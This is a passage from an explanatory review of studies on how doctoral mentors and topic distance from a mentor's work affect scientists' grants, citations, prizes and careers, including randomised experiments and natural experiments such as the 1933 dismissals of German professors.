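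This seems to conflict with the French finding that students whose theses were closest to their supervisors' work were less likely to stay in academia, but the two studies cover different stages. Everyone in Liénard's sample had already done a postdoc, which Patsali and colleagues would usually have counted as starting an academic career. A thesis somewhat distant from the supervisor's work might help a student get her first position, and working closely with a new mentor might then help her get a permanent one.

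The benefit of having different mentors also fits the small model of a mentor's bias, in which opinions from several people with independent biases were more useful than the same number of opinions from one person. However, Liénard and colleagues didn't measure judgement, and they point out that two mentors from different areas also give a scientist a wider range of professional contacts. They tested whether successful scientists had simply moved to a more prolific mentor or a more thriving area for their postdoc, and found no evidence for either explanation. They couldn't rule out that people who can work across two areas were more capable to begin with.

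### Computer scientists who stop publishing with their advisors

Some people advise young researchers to stop working with their advisor altogether, which goes further than choosing a different topic. Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022), in *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, tested this advice by calculating the share of each researcher's papers that their advisor co-authored in each year after the PhD. Their main sample was 3,401 computer scientists who had published for at least five years after graduating. A program sorted these researchers into three groups by how that share changed over time.

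| Co-authorship with the advisor | Share of researchers | Average h-index | Average total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops almost immediately | 57% | 24 | 2,311 |
| Fades over about five years | 34% | 22 | 1,924 |
| Continues at a high rate | 9% | 20 | 1,622 |

A researcher has an h-index of 24 if 24 of her papers have at least 24 citations each. Researchers who stopped publishing with their advisors almost immediately did significantly better than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Those who continued to publish heavily with their advisors also had careers about 10% shorter. Rosenfeld and Maksimov concluded that young computer scientists should stop collaborating with their advisors, "the sooner the better".

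That advice goes beyond the evidence, because success may lead to independence as well as result from it. A researcher whose career is going well may stop publishing with her advisor because she has her own funding, students and ideas. The groups also differed before graduation. Those who later stopped publishing with their advisor almost immediately had written 49% of their PhD papers with them, compared with 69% for those who continued at a high rate. The second group also graduated about a year and a half later on average, which may have given their papers less time to collect citations.

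As in the French study, the sample leaves out people whose careers ended early. Researchers who published for at least five years had written 18% more papers during the PhD than those who didn't, so the results may not apply to weaker students who would have left the field without their advisor's help.

Co-authorship doesn't measure topic overlap either. A researcher can leave her advisor's group and keep working on the same problem for ten years, or write a paper with her advisor on a topic new to both of them. In the French example, the student who worked on pressurised tubes wrote a paper with the professor that was less similar to her thesis than one the professor wrote without her.

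A complete break may also be unnecessary. *Exaptation* (2024) links more co-authorship with a mentor to lower impact, but links working with the mentor's former collaborators to higher impact. A researcher might therefore keep some benefits of her training without continuing to depend on her mentor.

### Junior and senior advisors

An advisor's time in academia may affect how closely they supervise and what they can offer a student later. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) compares 250,838 students who completed PhDs at US universities between 2006 and 2019. It counts advisors as early-career for the first ten years after their own PhD, mid-career for the next ten and late-career after that. It matches students on characteristics such as earlier publications and university rank.

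Students of early-career advisors published more papers and had more citations. Their odds of getting a US faculty position within five years were about 16% higher than for students of mid-career advisors and about 28% higher than for students of late-career advisors. According to earlier research cited by Hong and colleagues, junior advisors spend more time on individual students and are more directly involved in their projects. If so, these results are weak evidence that close involvement helps students get a job. But junior advisors are also under more pressure to publish before their tenure decisions, and may pass this pressure on to their students.

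Senior advisors seemed to offer other advantages. In most fields, their students were more likely to work with the advisor's collaborators, without the advisor, after graduation. Students of late-career advisors also wrote slightly more disruptive papers on average, but the difference was tiny and came from students whose work was already among the most disruptive. It disappeared when Hong and colleagues adjusted for how disruptive the advisors' own earlier papers had been. They suggest that senior advisors can pass on research taste. That would fit this pattern, but students may also have chosen advisors whose work resembled what they wanted to do.

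Graduates who got faculty positions sometimes got them at higher-ranked universities if their advisors were more senior. Among mathematics and computing graduates with similar publication records from the PhD, those with mid-career advisors had about 40% higher odds of a position in the second-highest tenth of universities than those with early-career advisors. Students of more senior advisors had comparable advantages in a few other fields, also below the top tenth.

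This comparison has the same weakness as the French citation results, because it includes only people who got a position. If junior advisors help some students who would otherwise have left academia get faculty jobs, many of those students will probably go to lower-ranked universities. That would lower the average university rank for junior advisors' students, even if no student got a worse job because her advisor was junior.

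## Topic overlap with the mentor and lifetime achievement

Ding and colleagues found that scientists who stay close to an advisor's topics do well in their first grant applications. Over a whole career, though, those who move away from the advisor's topics seem to do better. The evidence on careers comes from databases of who supervised whom, which researchers have joined to records of papers, citations and prizes. These records cover a great many people but, like the French theses, don't show who chose a student's topics.

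### Students of future prizewinners

Good mentors attract good students, so comparing prizewinners' students with other students would reveal little about mentoring. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to avoid this problem by studying mentors who had not yet won a prize. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than 1.1 million papers between 1960 and 2017.

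Ma and colleagues compared mentors who would later win a scientific prize with similar mentors who never did. They matched the two groups, up to the year of the prize, on 11 attributes: field, gender, year of first publication, university rank, topic expertise, journal impact, h-index, and numbers of papers, citations, co-authors and students. Among the future prizewinners' students, they counted only those who graduated before the prize. An applicant comparing two such mentors on paper would see no difference, so both should attract equally able students. The researchers therefore attribute later differences between the students to the future prizewinner's hidden skill in doing and communicating prizewinning research.

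The two groups of students looked alike at first. About 5% of each group got their first job at a top-tier university and about 65% at a second-tier one. The groups later trained similar numbers of students themselves. Ma and colleagues also found no significant difference in IQ in a sample with scores from Mensa, but this is weak evidence that the groups were alike because Mensa admits only people with very high scores.

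Their later careers were quite different. The table shows how much more likely the future prizewinners' students were to succeed, first in the raw data and then in a regression. The regression figures are ratios of odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A "superstar" had won a prize, belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences, and was in the top quarter of the field for citations.

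| Outcome for the student | Raw ratio | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joined the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Became a superstar | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The regression compares students within matched groups of mentors and adjusts for other differences, including whether the mentor belonged to the Academy. Membership is a visible honour and wasn't one of the 11 attributes, so this adjustment probably removes some selection. But the regression also adjusts for the student's own citations, so it leaves out any benefit that comes from a good mentor helping a student write papers that people cite more. The estimate of 2.1 is safer to quote than 5.2, but it could be too high or too low.

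The 11 measures also did not capture the future prizewinner's ability, but people in the field could have noticed it through talks, drafts and gossip. A student who already had good taste may therefore have recognized the better mentor, as Zuckerman's laureates may have done.

Ma and colleagues repeated the raw comparison with students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, and the ratio for winning a prize was 5.7. Those students are unlikely to have foreseen the prize. However, a student could still win her own prize after her mentor's, when the mentor's recommendation would carry more weight. In *Scientific prize network predicts who pushes the boundaries of science*, Ma and Uzzi (2018) traced the supervisors and co-authors of 2,034 prizewinners and found that 74% belonged to a single connected network. Skills passing from mentor to student could produce such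 a network, but so could a small circle of people who nominate one another.

### Ten years behind

For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations, papers and co-authors than the other students. They averaged 28 citations a year, for example, against 37. They then overtook the other group in citations, papers and h-index. This reversal is surprising because an early lead in science normally grows.

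This delay resembles the short-term disadvantage of autonomy that Shibayama found in Japan. But Ma and colleagues didn't measure autonomy. They compared students of two kinds of mentor, not students whose topics were close to or distant from their mentor's, so the delay doesn't show that the benefits of leaving a mentor's topics come late.

Uzzi offered a guess at the reason in Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020). He said that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish and that scientists take time to see the value of controversial ideas. Whatever the reason, a university that ranked these mentors by their students' citations five years after the PhD would have put the future prizewinners below the others.

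Roberta Sinatra, who studies scientific careers at the IT University of Copenhagen, praised the study's controls but told Chemistry World that it leaves out students who never published or left science early. She asked whether prizewinning mentors might have more such students because they are too busy with their own careers to look after weaker ones. If so, some of the apparent benefit would come from excluding students who would have lowered the average.

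### New topics and shared papers

Among all the students, regardless of mentor, those whose topics differed more from their mentor's were more likely to win prizes. Students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were less likely to win one. Ma and colleagues report that going from no shared papers to all shared papers lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5, which multiplies the odds by e^−1.5, or about 0.22. A 5% chance of a prize would fall to about 1.2%.

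The coefficients in their regressions are steeper, at −2.8 and −3.1. Going from no shared papers to all of them would leave 5 or 6% of the original odds, but hardly anyone makes that change. A rise from 10% to 40% would multiply the odds by 0.64 using the earlier, less steep coefficient and by about 0.4 using −3.1.

Some of this link may come from how the share of papers written with the mentor is calculated. Suppose two students each write five papers with their mentor during the PhD. One publishes five more papers and stops, so half her papers are with the mentor. The other publishes 95 more, so only 5% of hers are. The second student is more likely to win a prize because she had a long and productive career, even if she was no more independent as a student. The adjustments for citations and co-authors probably correct only part of this problem.

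Ma and colleagues conclude that students gain most from mentorship when they break away from their mentor's research. Uzzi went further in Kellogg Insight, saying that what a great mentor teaches is worth even more when the student works on an original topic. The published regressions estimate separate effects for having a future prizewinner as a mentor and for working on different topics from the mentor, so they don't test whether either one makes the other more valuable. The better evidence is from Japan, where Wang and Shibayama found that professors passed on their originality only to students who had worked on topics far from the professors' own.

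Students did worse when their mentor had trained more people, and when they graduated later among the mentor's students. Ma and colleagues relate both results to how much attention a mentor can give each student. A student may therefore do best with a mentor who gives her a lot of time and doesn't mind if she moves away from the mentor's subject.

### How far to move

Ma and colleagues fitted a single slope to topic difference, so they couldn't find a point beyond which a greater difference starts to hurt. Xing, Sun and colleagues looked for one in *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024). They used over 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, involving about 80,000 scientists who had each published at least 20 papers.

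For each pair, they drew a network of all the papers that either person had written, and linked two papers if some later paper cited both. A program then divided the network into clusters of closely linked papers, and each cluster with at least ten papers counted as a topic. A topic was "new" if only the student had published on it. The ratio R describes how much of her range was new:

R = new topics ÷ all the student's topics

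They also split the mentor's topics into primary and secondary ones. A topic was primary if the mentor had written more papers on it than on their median topic. For example, if a mentor has five topics with 60, 30, 20, 15 and 10 papers, the median is 20, so the topics with 60 and 30 papers are primary and the other three are secondary. If a student publishes on the 30-paper topic, the two smallest ones and two topics of her own, R is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. R would still be 0.4 if nearly all her papers were on one of them, because it counts topics, not papers.

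The main analyses of topic choice included only students who published their first paper before 1990, so that their careers could span at least 30 years. The most-cited fifth of these students were more likely than students in general to combine their mentor's topics with new ones, and slightly less likely to work only on new ones. They were also less likely to have an R above roughly 0.7 to 0.8. In both groups, the smallest share of citations came from the mentor's primary topics.

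Students who eventually overtook their mentor in total citations concentrated on the mentor's secondary topics early in their careers. Xing and colleagues suggest that students start on something the mentor knows but doesn't specialise in, then branch out. In chemistry, about 37% of all students had more impact than their mentor in secondary topics but not in primary ones, while only 1% had more impact in primary topics but not in secondary ones.

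Much of that sharp contrast probably comes from the definitions. A mentor has more papers on primary topics, so a student needs more papers to catch up there. In the example above, a student with 20 papers on each of the mentor's largest and smallest topics would trail the mentor by 40 papers on the largest and lead by ten on the smallest, even if every paper were equally good.

The label "secondary" can also hide where a topic came from. If a student brings her own idea to the laboratory and publishes one paper on it with her mentor, the topic no longer counts as new to the mentor and will usually count as secondary. Some of the students who seemed to start at the edge of their mentor's expertise may have started with their own question.

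### The inverted U

For their main result, Xing and colleagues use a measure of distance instead of R. Two papers in the network are linked if some later paper cites both, and the distance between any two papers is the number of links in the shortest path between them. The distance between a student and her mentor is the average distance between her papers and the mentor's, taken over every pair. If each has two papers, and the four distances are 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2.

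In all three fields, students' total citations rose with distance up to a point and then fell. To test for such a pattern, researchers fit a curve of this form:

impact = a + b × distance − c × distance²

With invented values of b = 8 and c = 2, impact is a + 6 at a distance of 1, a + 8 at 2, and a + 6 at 3. In general, the curve peaks at a distance of b ÷ (2c). Xing and colleagues' estimates had the same signs as these values in each field after they adjusted for the length of the student's career, her number of papers and her mentor's citations.

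The network measure could mislead because papers with few citations have few links, so they tend to lie far from everything else. A student with little impact could look distant for that reason alone. Xing and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a distance based only on titles and abstracts, and the inverted U remained. The result is therefore much less likely to be a by-product of how they drew the network.

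This finding is still hard to turn into advice. All the variables in the regressions together explain only 16 to 20% of the variation in students' citations, so a student's place on the curve would be a weak predictor of her own prospects. Her average distance over a career also can't be calculated until the career is over. "Moderate" means moderate compared with the other scientists in the sample.

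These regressions include only people whose careers lasted at least 30 years, which excludes students who tried to become independent early and then left academia, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. If mainly the strongest of the students who tried this stayed, distance would look better than it is. But Woo and Shibayama found only a small average link between distance and leaving, so this probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the curve.

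Xing and colleagues suggest two causes for the lower lifetime achievement of students whose topics are farthest from their mentor's. Earlier research has found that papers far from a scientist's previous work tend to receive fewer citations, and a student who moves far from her mentor's topics may lose access to the mentor's contacts and resources. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

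### Supervisors from different lineages

A student can also get distance by having two supervisors who think differently. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied 95,502 scientists, mostly in mathematics and nearby parts of physics and chemistry, who earned PhDs between 1945 and 2000. It measured success by the number of PhD students a scientist later supervised, and counted supervising none as failure.

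For the 9,296 scientists with two supervisors, they measured how far apart the supervisors were in the academic family tree:

diversity = 1 − (1 ÷ steps between the supervisors)

If one supervisor trained the other, they are one step apart and their diversity score is 0. Two supervisors who had the same advisor are two steps apart and score 0.5. Supervisors with no known common ancestor score 1, and 44% of the pairs did.

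Moving from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of never supervising anyone by 1.135. Among those in a position to supervise, it multiplied the expected number of students by 1.074. Diverse supervisors were therefore associated with both more failure and more success, though both effects are small and the association with failure is only just statistically significant.

The two effects roughly cancel out. If half of 100 scientists with similar supervisors never supervise anyone and the rest supervise four students each, they supervise 200 students in total. Among 100 scientists with the most diverse supervisors, about 47 would supervise 4.3 students each, for a total of about 201. The average barely changes, but more scientists supervise no one, and the others supervise slightly more students each.

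Liénard and colleagues, by contrast, had found that scientists with dissimilar mentors were more likely to stay in academia. They compared the mentors' papers, whereas Wuestman and colleagues compared ancestry. Two supervisors with unrelated ancestors may work on the same problem. Wuestman and colleagues explain their result by arguing that unrelated expertise is hard to combine but sometimes produces something truly new. They didn't look at the research itself, so this is an interpretation.

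### Early grants and late prizes

The early-career and lifetime findings seem to give opposite advice, but the researchers who produced them were studying different things.

| Study | Outcome | Period | People included | Measure of closeness or distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Grants, papers and citations | First ten years of running a laboratory | US biomedical scientists who already ran laboratories | Overlap with the advisor's research |
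| Patsali and colleagues | Starting an academic career | Two to six years after the thesis | French science and engineering graduates | Thesis against the supervisor's most similar paper |
| Ma and colleagues | Prizes and Academy membership | Whole career | Scientists in four fields with known mentors | Difference in topics, and share of papers written together |
| Xing and colleagues | Citations | 30 years or more | Chemists, neuroscientists and physicists with at least 20 papers | Average distance between all their papers |

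A single scientist could fit both patterns. She might write her thesis on her mentor's subject, win her first grant to continue it, and open a new line of research in her forties. Ding and colleagues would count her as close to her advisor, and Xing and colleagues might place her a moderate distance away. Xing's timing data are consistent with such careers. In the first ten years, students in general gained about as much impact from their mentor's primary topics as from the secondary ones. Secondary topics brought more impact than primary ones in the second decade, and new topics did too after about 20 years.

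If many careers look like this, there is no conflict, and a student could reasonably stay close at first and leave later. But the students who overtook their mentors concentrated on secondary topics early on, so waiting may not be the best plan for everyone. Distance may also result from success rather than cause it, as it may have for the computer scientists who stopped publishing with their advisors.

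Another possibility is that distance from the mentor's topic makes careers more variable. In the invented example below, each student's career gets an achievement score. Choosing a distant topic lowers the average score slightly but widens the spread. The percentages are based on scores that follow a bell curve.

| | Close topics | Distant topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 47 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 15 |
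| Score above 40, enough for a first grant | 84% | 68% |
| Score above 80, enough for a major prize | 0.13% | 1.4% |

Working on a topic far from their mentor's reduces students' chance of a grant by 16 percentage points but makes a prize about ten times as likely. Researchers would therefore give students opposite advice depending on whether they had studied grants or prizes. Most students would still be better off staying close to their mentor's topic, because a prize is very unlikely either way, but a funder who cared mainly about rare breakthroughs would want more of them to move away from it.

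There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Wuestman and colleagues found a wider spread, but the effect was small and concerned the distance between two supervisors. Wang and Shibayama report that novel papers vary more in their success than ordinary ones, which also gives the explanation some support.

Tacit knowledge is the most popular explanation and the least tested. Ding and colleagues use it to explain why scientists do well on their advisor's topics. Ma and colleagues use it to explain why scientists do well on other topics, arguing that tacit skills transfer to new problems. Both could be right if there are two kinds of tacit knowledge. Knowing how to make a particular experiment work is useful mainly on the mentor's subject, whereas knowing how to pick a problem should be useful anywhere. Because tacit knowledge has been used to explain opposite results, it needs to be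 tested directly, but neither group measured what students had learned.

Credit may matter as well. Ma and colleagues note that writing many papers with a mentor can give the impression that a student isn't independent. If prize committees assume that the famous mentor had the ideas, a student who stays will win fewer prizes than her work deserves. Leaving would then improve her reputation without improving her research. In the data on prizes, this would look the same as a real gain in quality.

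### Citations, prizes and important problems

Lifetime achievement seems closer to good taste than a first grant, since a scientist with decades of citations has presumably picked some good problems. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies this view to training an AI system. It defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and uses feedback such as citations to teach the system which of two papers is better.

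Citations depend heavily on how many people work in an area. If 2,000 papers a year appear on a popular problem and 1% of them cite a scientist's work, she gets 20 citations a year. A scientist working on a neglected problem with 40 papers a year would need half of them to cite her to match that. The neglected problem may be the more important one, and choosing it early may have taken better judgement.

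*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out that people also cite papers to criticise them or to fill in background. Academics usually define research quality by rigour, originality and significance. Citations have some bearing on significance, but they mostly reflect what other researchers found useful for work they had already chosen to do.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents can anticipate what human researchers will work on next, and it treats agreement with the field more cautiously. An agent can match the field's later choices without proposing better research, or differ from them because it found a valuable direction that nobody pursued. Likewise, a student who notices a problem that her whole community overlooks will be cited less for it.

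Prizes may reflect importance better than the measures of novelty used in Japan, because committees can look back over decades and judge what mattered. According to *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), Nobel Prizes tend to go to work that laid the foundations for later research, not to the work that scores highest on surprise.

But work becomes foundational only when other people build on it, and prizes influence what they build on. Tian et al. (2025), in *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, cite evidence that an unexpected surge of researchers moves into a topic after someone wins a prize for it. The prize may therefore cause some of the topic's later importance. Prizes also go repeatedly to the same people. In Ma and Uzzi's data on more than 10,000 winners, 64% had won at least two different prizes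 and 14% had won five or more. Some of these scientists probably made several great contributions, but committees may also find it safer to honour someone who has already won.

Luck is another problem with judging taste by citations and prizes. Ten students might each choose a different problem with a one-in-ten chance of transforming their field. If one succeeds, she may win a prize, while the other nine, who chose equally well, achieve little. Judging their taste would require knowing what else they could have worked on and what they knew when they chose. Citations and prizes don't record any of this, nor do they show who chose the problem. A scientist can win a prize for solving a problem that her mentor gave her, and the prize is then better evidence of the mentor's taste than of hers.

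## What experiments and the sudden loss of a mentor show about cause

Databases of scientific careers cover hundreds of thousands of people, but a larger sample doesn't remove a selection effect. If students with good taste seek out certain mentors, those mentors will seem to produce good taste even if they don't. Researchers can tell whether mentors cause the differences between their students only if something other than the students' and mentors' wishes decides who gets which kind of mentoring. A lottery can do this, and so can an event that removes mentors for reasons unrelated to their students, though less neatly.

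### What random assignment would add

In the earlier example of two mentors with 100 newcomers each, freedom had no effect. The mentor who asked for proposals still ended up with 52 independent researchers and the other with 28, because most people with their own research question chose the first mentor. If a lottery had assigned the same 200 people, each mentor would have had about 50 with a question, and about 40 of each mentor's newcomers would have become independent. Freedom would then not have appeared to help, even if nobody had asked who had a question.

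Assigning students to mentors by lottery balances the groups, on average, even on traits nobody measured, such as curiosity, stubbornness and existing taste. Ma and colleagues could balance only what they had measured when they matched mentors who later won prizes with similar mentors who didn't. A lottery also rules out one kind of reverse causation, because a student's behavior can't affect the assignment. A mentor in a trial might still take over when a student struggled, but researchers can compare the groups as originally assigned, whatever the mentors did later.

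Universities almost never assign doctoral students to supervisors at random. Students usually pick a supervisor for the subject, and a random one might know nothing about it. Grants often pay for a particular project, and a bad match can set a student back years. Few people would agree to take part in such an experiment.

A trial would also have to be large. A standard formula gives the number of students needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

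students per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that become independent. If freedom raised the share from 40% to 50%, researchers would need 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 384 students in each group. They would need more if several students shared a mentor. They might also have to wait ten years for the results. Researchers have instead randomised smaller things, such as who picks the idea on a short course and which mentors receive training.

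### Choosing an idea on a business course

*Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the question of who should pick the problem. In a compulsory entrepreneurship course for engineering undergraduates in Germany, the researchers divided 939 students into 310 teams, nearly all of three people. Over 11 weeks, each team developed a business idea and a pitch of up to ten slides.

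A lottery decided whether students could choose their idea, their teammates, both or neither. Teams that could not choose their idea received one of 15 at random, with a page that described a problem and pointed towards a solution. The others spent a session generating ideas and could pursue any that solved a problem or added value, as long as it had a potential market and could bring in revenue. Each class had a teaching assistant and an experienced entrepreneur as mentors. Neither the mentors nor the students knew about the experiment.

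Forty entrepreneurs and investors then judged the pitches without seeing the teams' names, and three of them scored each pitch. Each judge rated the pitches' novelty, feasibility, market potential and chance of success, said how likely they were to invite each team to a meeting, and divided a fictional $1 million among the pitches they had read. The table compares each group with the students who chose neither. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the last two in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

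| What students chose | Overall score | Novelty | Evaluators' estimate of success | Team's own estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates only | +0.20 | +0.09 | +4.5 | −6.6 |
| Idea only | +0.40* | +0.51* | +9.4* | −1.2 |
| Both | +0.10 | +0.27* | +2.1 | +13.8* |

Students who chose only their idea did best. Evaluators gave their pitches an average of about $31,100 of the fictional money, compared with $20,400 for students who chose both their idea and their teammates and $14,100 for those who chose neither. The benefit of choosing teammates was smaller and only borderline significant.

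Students who chose both their idea and their teammates did no better overall than students who chose neither, although their pitches were more novel. The effect of choosing an idea therefore depended on how the team was formed. It raised the overall score by 0.40 among students with assigned teammates, but changed it by −0.10 (0.10 − 0.20) among those who had picked their teammates, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

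Boss and colleagues suspect that overconfidence caused the drop in performance among teams that chose both their teammates and their idea. These teams rated their own chance of success almost 14 points higher than the teams that chose neither, while the evaluators saw little difference. Friends working on their own idea may reassure each other and stop looking for criticism. This evidence is tentative because students gave the ratings after their final presentation, so the overconfidence may have accompanied the weaker work without causing it. Self-chosen teams were also less diverse, but this didn't explain the drop.

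In the side test most useful for understanding taste, Boss and colleagues had 20 online raters score 15 of the students' own ideas and the 15 assigned ones, all written up in the same format. The raters found no significant difference between the two sets. Students who chose their ideas apparently didn't choose better ones, but did more with them. A better fit between the idea and the team's interests and skills accounted for about 13% of the benefit, and Boss and colleagues attribute part of the rest to motivation. The raters weren't experts and scored only ten ideas each, so they could have missed a modest difference in quality. Still, choosing a project can improve a student's work even if the student has shown no skill at choosing. Nobody tested whether these students would pick a better idea next time.

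The size of the benefit is also less certain than it appears in the table. Before any statistical adjustment, overall scores were 0.05 higher for students who chose teammates, 0.27 higher for those who chose ideas (compared with 0.40 in the table) and 0.10 higher for those who chose both. The larger figures in the table come partly from adjusting for mentors, who weren't evenly spread across the groups. The adjustment changes the order of the groups little.

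A business pitch is more like a research proposal than like research itself. Both describe something that doesn't exist yet, and experienced people judge whether it is promising. Like many new researchers, these students were beginners with a few weeks and a weekly meeting with a mentor. But none of them had to make the product work, whereas a researcher's idea has to hold up in experiments. An undergraduate may also know from daily life what customers want, while a newcomer to a technical field has little idea what the field needs.

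The assigned ideas came from a lottery, too. A good mentor who assigns a problem will think about what suits the student, which may provide some of the fit that made choosing useful. The experiment is therefore evidence that choosing an idea can be better than receiving one at random, but much weaker evidence that a student's choice is better than a thoughtful mentor's. Boss and colleagues also urge caution about generalising from students to working entrepreneurs and employees.

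### Training mentors

Researchers can also try to change how students' existing mentors behave. Pfund et al. (2014) did this with 283 pairs of mentors and mentees in medical research at 16 institutions in the United States and Puerto Rico. They randomly assigned 144 of the mentors to an eight-hour course and the other 139 to no course. Most of the mentees were postdoctoral researchers or junior faculty, further along than a typical new student.

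The course used case studies to teach six skills, including fostering a mentee's independence. Mentors rated their own skills on a seven-point scale before the course and again three months after it. The average rating rose by 0.40 among mentors who took the course and by 0.18 among those who didn't.

At the end, Pfund et al. also asked everyone to rate how skilled the mentors had been at the start. By this measure, trained mentors improved by 0.70 and the others by 0.20, mainly because trained mentors now rated their earlier skill lower than they had at the time. They may have learned what they had been doing badly, but they may also have wanted to believe that eight hours of training had been worthwhile.

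The mentees' ratings are better evidence because 93% of them didn't know whether their mentor had taken the course. The two groups didn't differ significantly when mentees rated their mentors before and after, but looking back, mentees reported larger improvements in trained mentors (0.35 against 0.16), including in how well the mentors fostered independence (0.33 against 0.15). In interviews, 44% of mentees with trained mentors described two or more positive changes in the mentor's behaviour, compared with 24% of the others.

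The mentors' interviews show why a control group matters. After the course, 87% of trained mentors said they had changed something about their mentoring, but so did 42% of untrained mentors, perhaps because the first interview had made them think about how they mentored.

Pfund et al. didn't measure who chose the mentees' topics, how original their work was or how well they judged problems. The trial was also too short to track grants, publications and careers. The independence score measures the mentor's skill at encouraging independence, not whether the mentee became independent. Because the course taught six skills together, a later improvement in mentees' careers wouldn't have shown which skill was responsible. The mentors were also volunteers. Pfund et al. contacted 1,261 and enrolled 283, and a controlling supervisor who sees no need for training is probably less likely to sign up.

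In another trial, Lewis, Martina and colleagues randomised 150 pairs of mentors and scholars from underrepresented groups in biomedical and behavioural science, to test mentor training, peer mentoring and a combination of the two. They expected all three to improve the perceived quality and breadth of the pairs' discussions. *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence* (2019) compared ways of delivering the training, and its results favoured online courses, alone or combined with in-person meetings. These trials show that researchers can randomise mentoring without breaking up existing pairs, which makes it more surprising that they haven't done so to compare assigned problems with chosen ones.

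### Professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

Some of the strongest evidence that teachers affect doctoral students' careers comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of professors. In April 1933, it passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. Most university professors were civil servants, so the law applied to them. German universities lost 18% of their mathematics professors within two years. Those dismissed had produced 47% of the profession's output, measured by papers weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematics professors.

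*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses the dismissals to study 690 people who earned mathematics PhDs in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average citations of its professors' papers from 1925 to 1932. Good students normally go to good departments, which makes it hard to tell what the departments add. But the dismissals changed departments abruptly, for reasons unrelated to how promising their students were. Some departments lost their best people, 15 of the 33 lost nobody, and ten rose in average quality because the professors they lost had been less productive than the rest.

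His method is a version of difference-in-differences. In an invented example, the share of students who publish their thesis in a top journal falls from 30% to 18% at departments that lost good professors, and from 20% to 17% at departments that lost nobody. The three-point fall reflects whatever affected all departments, such as the effects of Nazi policy on all students. Subtracting it from the 12-point fall leaves nine points for the dismissals. The method works only if both groups of departments would otherwise have followed the same trend, but they don't need to have been equally good at the start.

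The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

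These effects are large, and some appeared decades after the PhD. They make it hard to argue that famous teachers merely attract students who would have succeeded anywhere, which is the main doubt about the Nobel laureates' testimony.

However, Waldinger measured the quality of whole departments, so he can't separate the effect of a student's own supervisor from that of the lecturers, seminars and other professors. All four of his outcomes measure publication or career success, not what the students worked on. A student who lost an outstanding professor might have done worse because she missed out on their judgement, technical help, reputation or letters of recommendation. The dismissals also didn't change supervision style in any known way, since a brilliant professor could have been controlling or hands-off.

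*Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study that also uses the dismissals, hints at the mechanism. It finds that the quality of local colleagues mattered a great deal for doctoral students but did not affect how productive established professors were. The professors depended instead on good co-authors, wherever those worked. The study's explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university. If so, a supervisor's quality matters most to students who have little access to anyone else.

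### What happens to a field when its star dies

The dismissals show what students lose when good researchers leave. A leading researcher's presence can also discourage work. To look for this effect in the life sciences, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper a scientist's laboratory had published in the last five years of the scientist's life, a program found other papers on similar subjects, and the researchers treated each set as a small subfield. They then made the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Waldinger, between 3,076 of these subfields and 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

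After a star died, papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21%, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. Co-authors typically wrote 11 of every 100 papers in a subfield, so these changes would mean about two fewer papers from them and eight more from everyone else, a net gain of five or six. This roughly matches Azoulay and colleagues' direct estimate of a 5% net gain, though that estimate isn't statistically certain.

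The extra papers mostly came from researchers who had been working in other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different sources. The number of papers by non-collaborators that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14%, while the number that cited at least some of its work didn't increase. The number of papers that didn't cite the star grew about twice as much as the number that did.

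Many of the new papers were also influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise at all. This suggests that people had held back from trying good approaches to the star's problems. The result fits the earlier model in which mentors from the same group share a bias, since people from outside the group may be the first to correct it.

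Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leader was enough to put outsiders off. They don't think the stars used control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away, because few had such control when they died, and the increase in outsiders was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. The stars' former collaborators may matter too. Fewer outsiders seemed to enter where these collaborators controlled funding or publication, or where they formed a close network.

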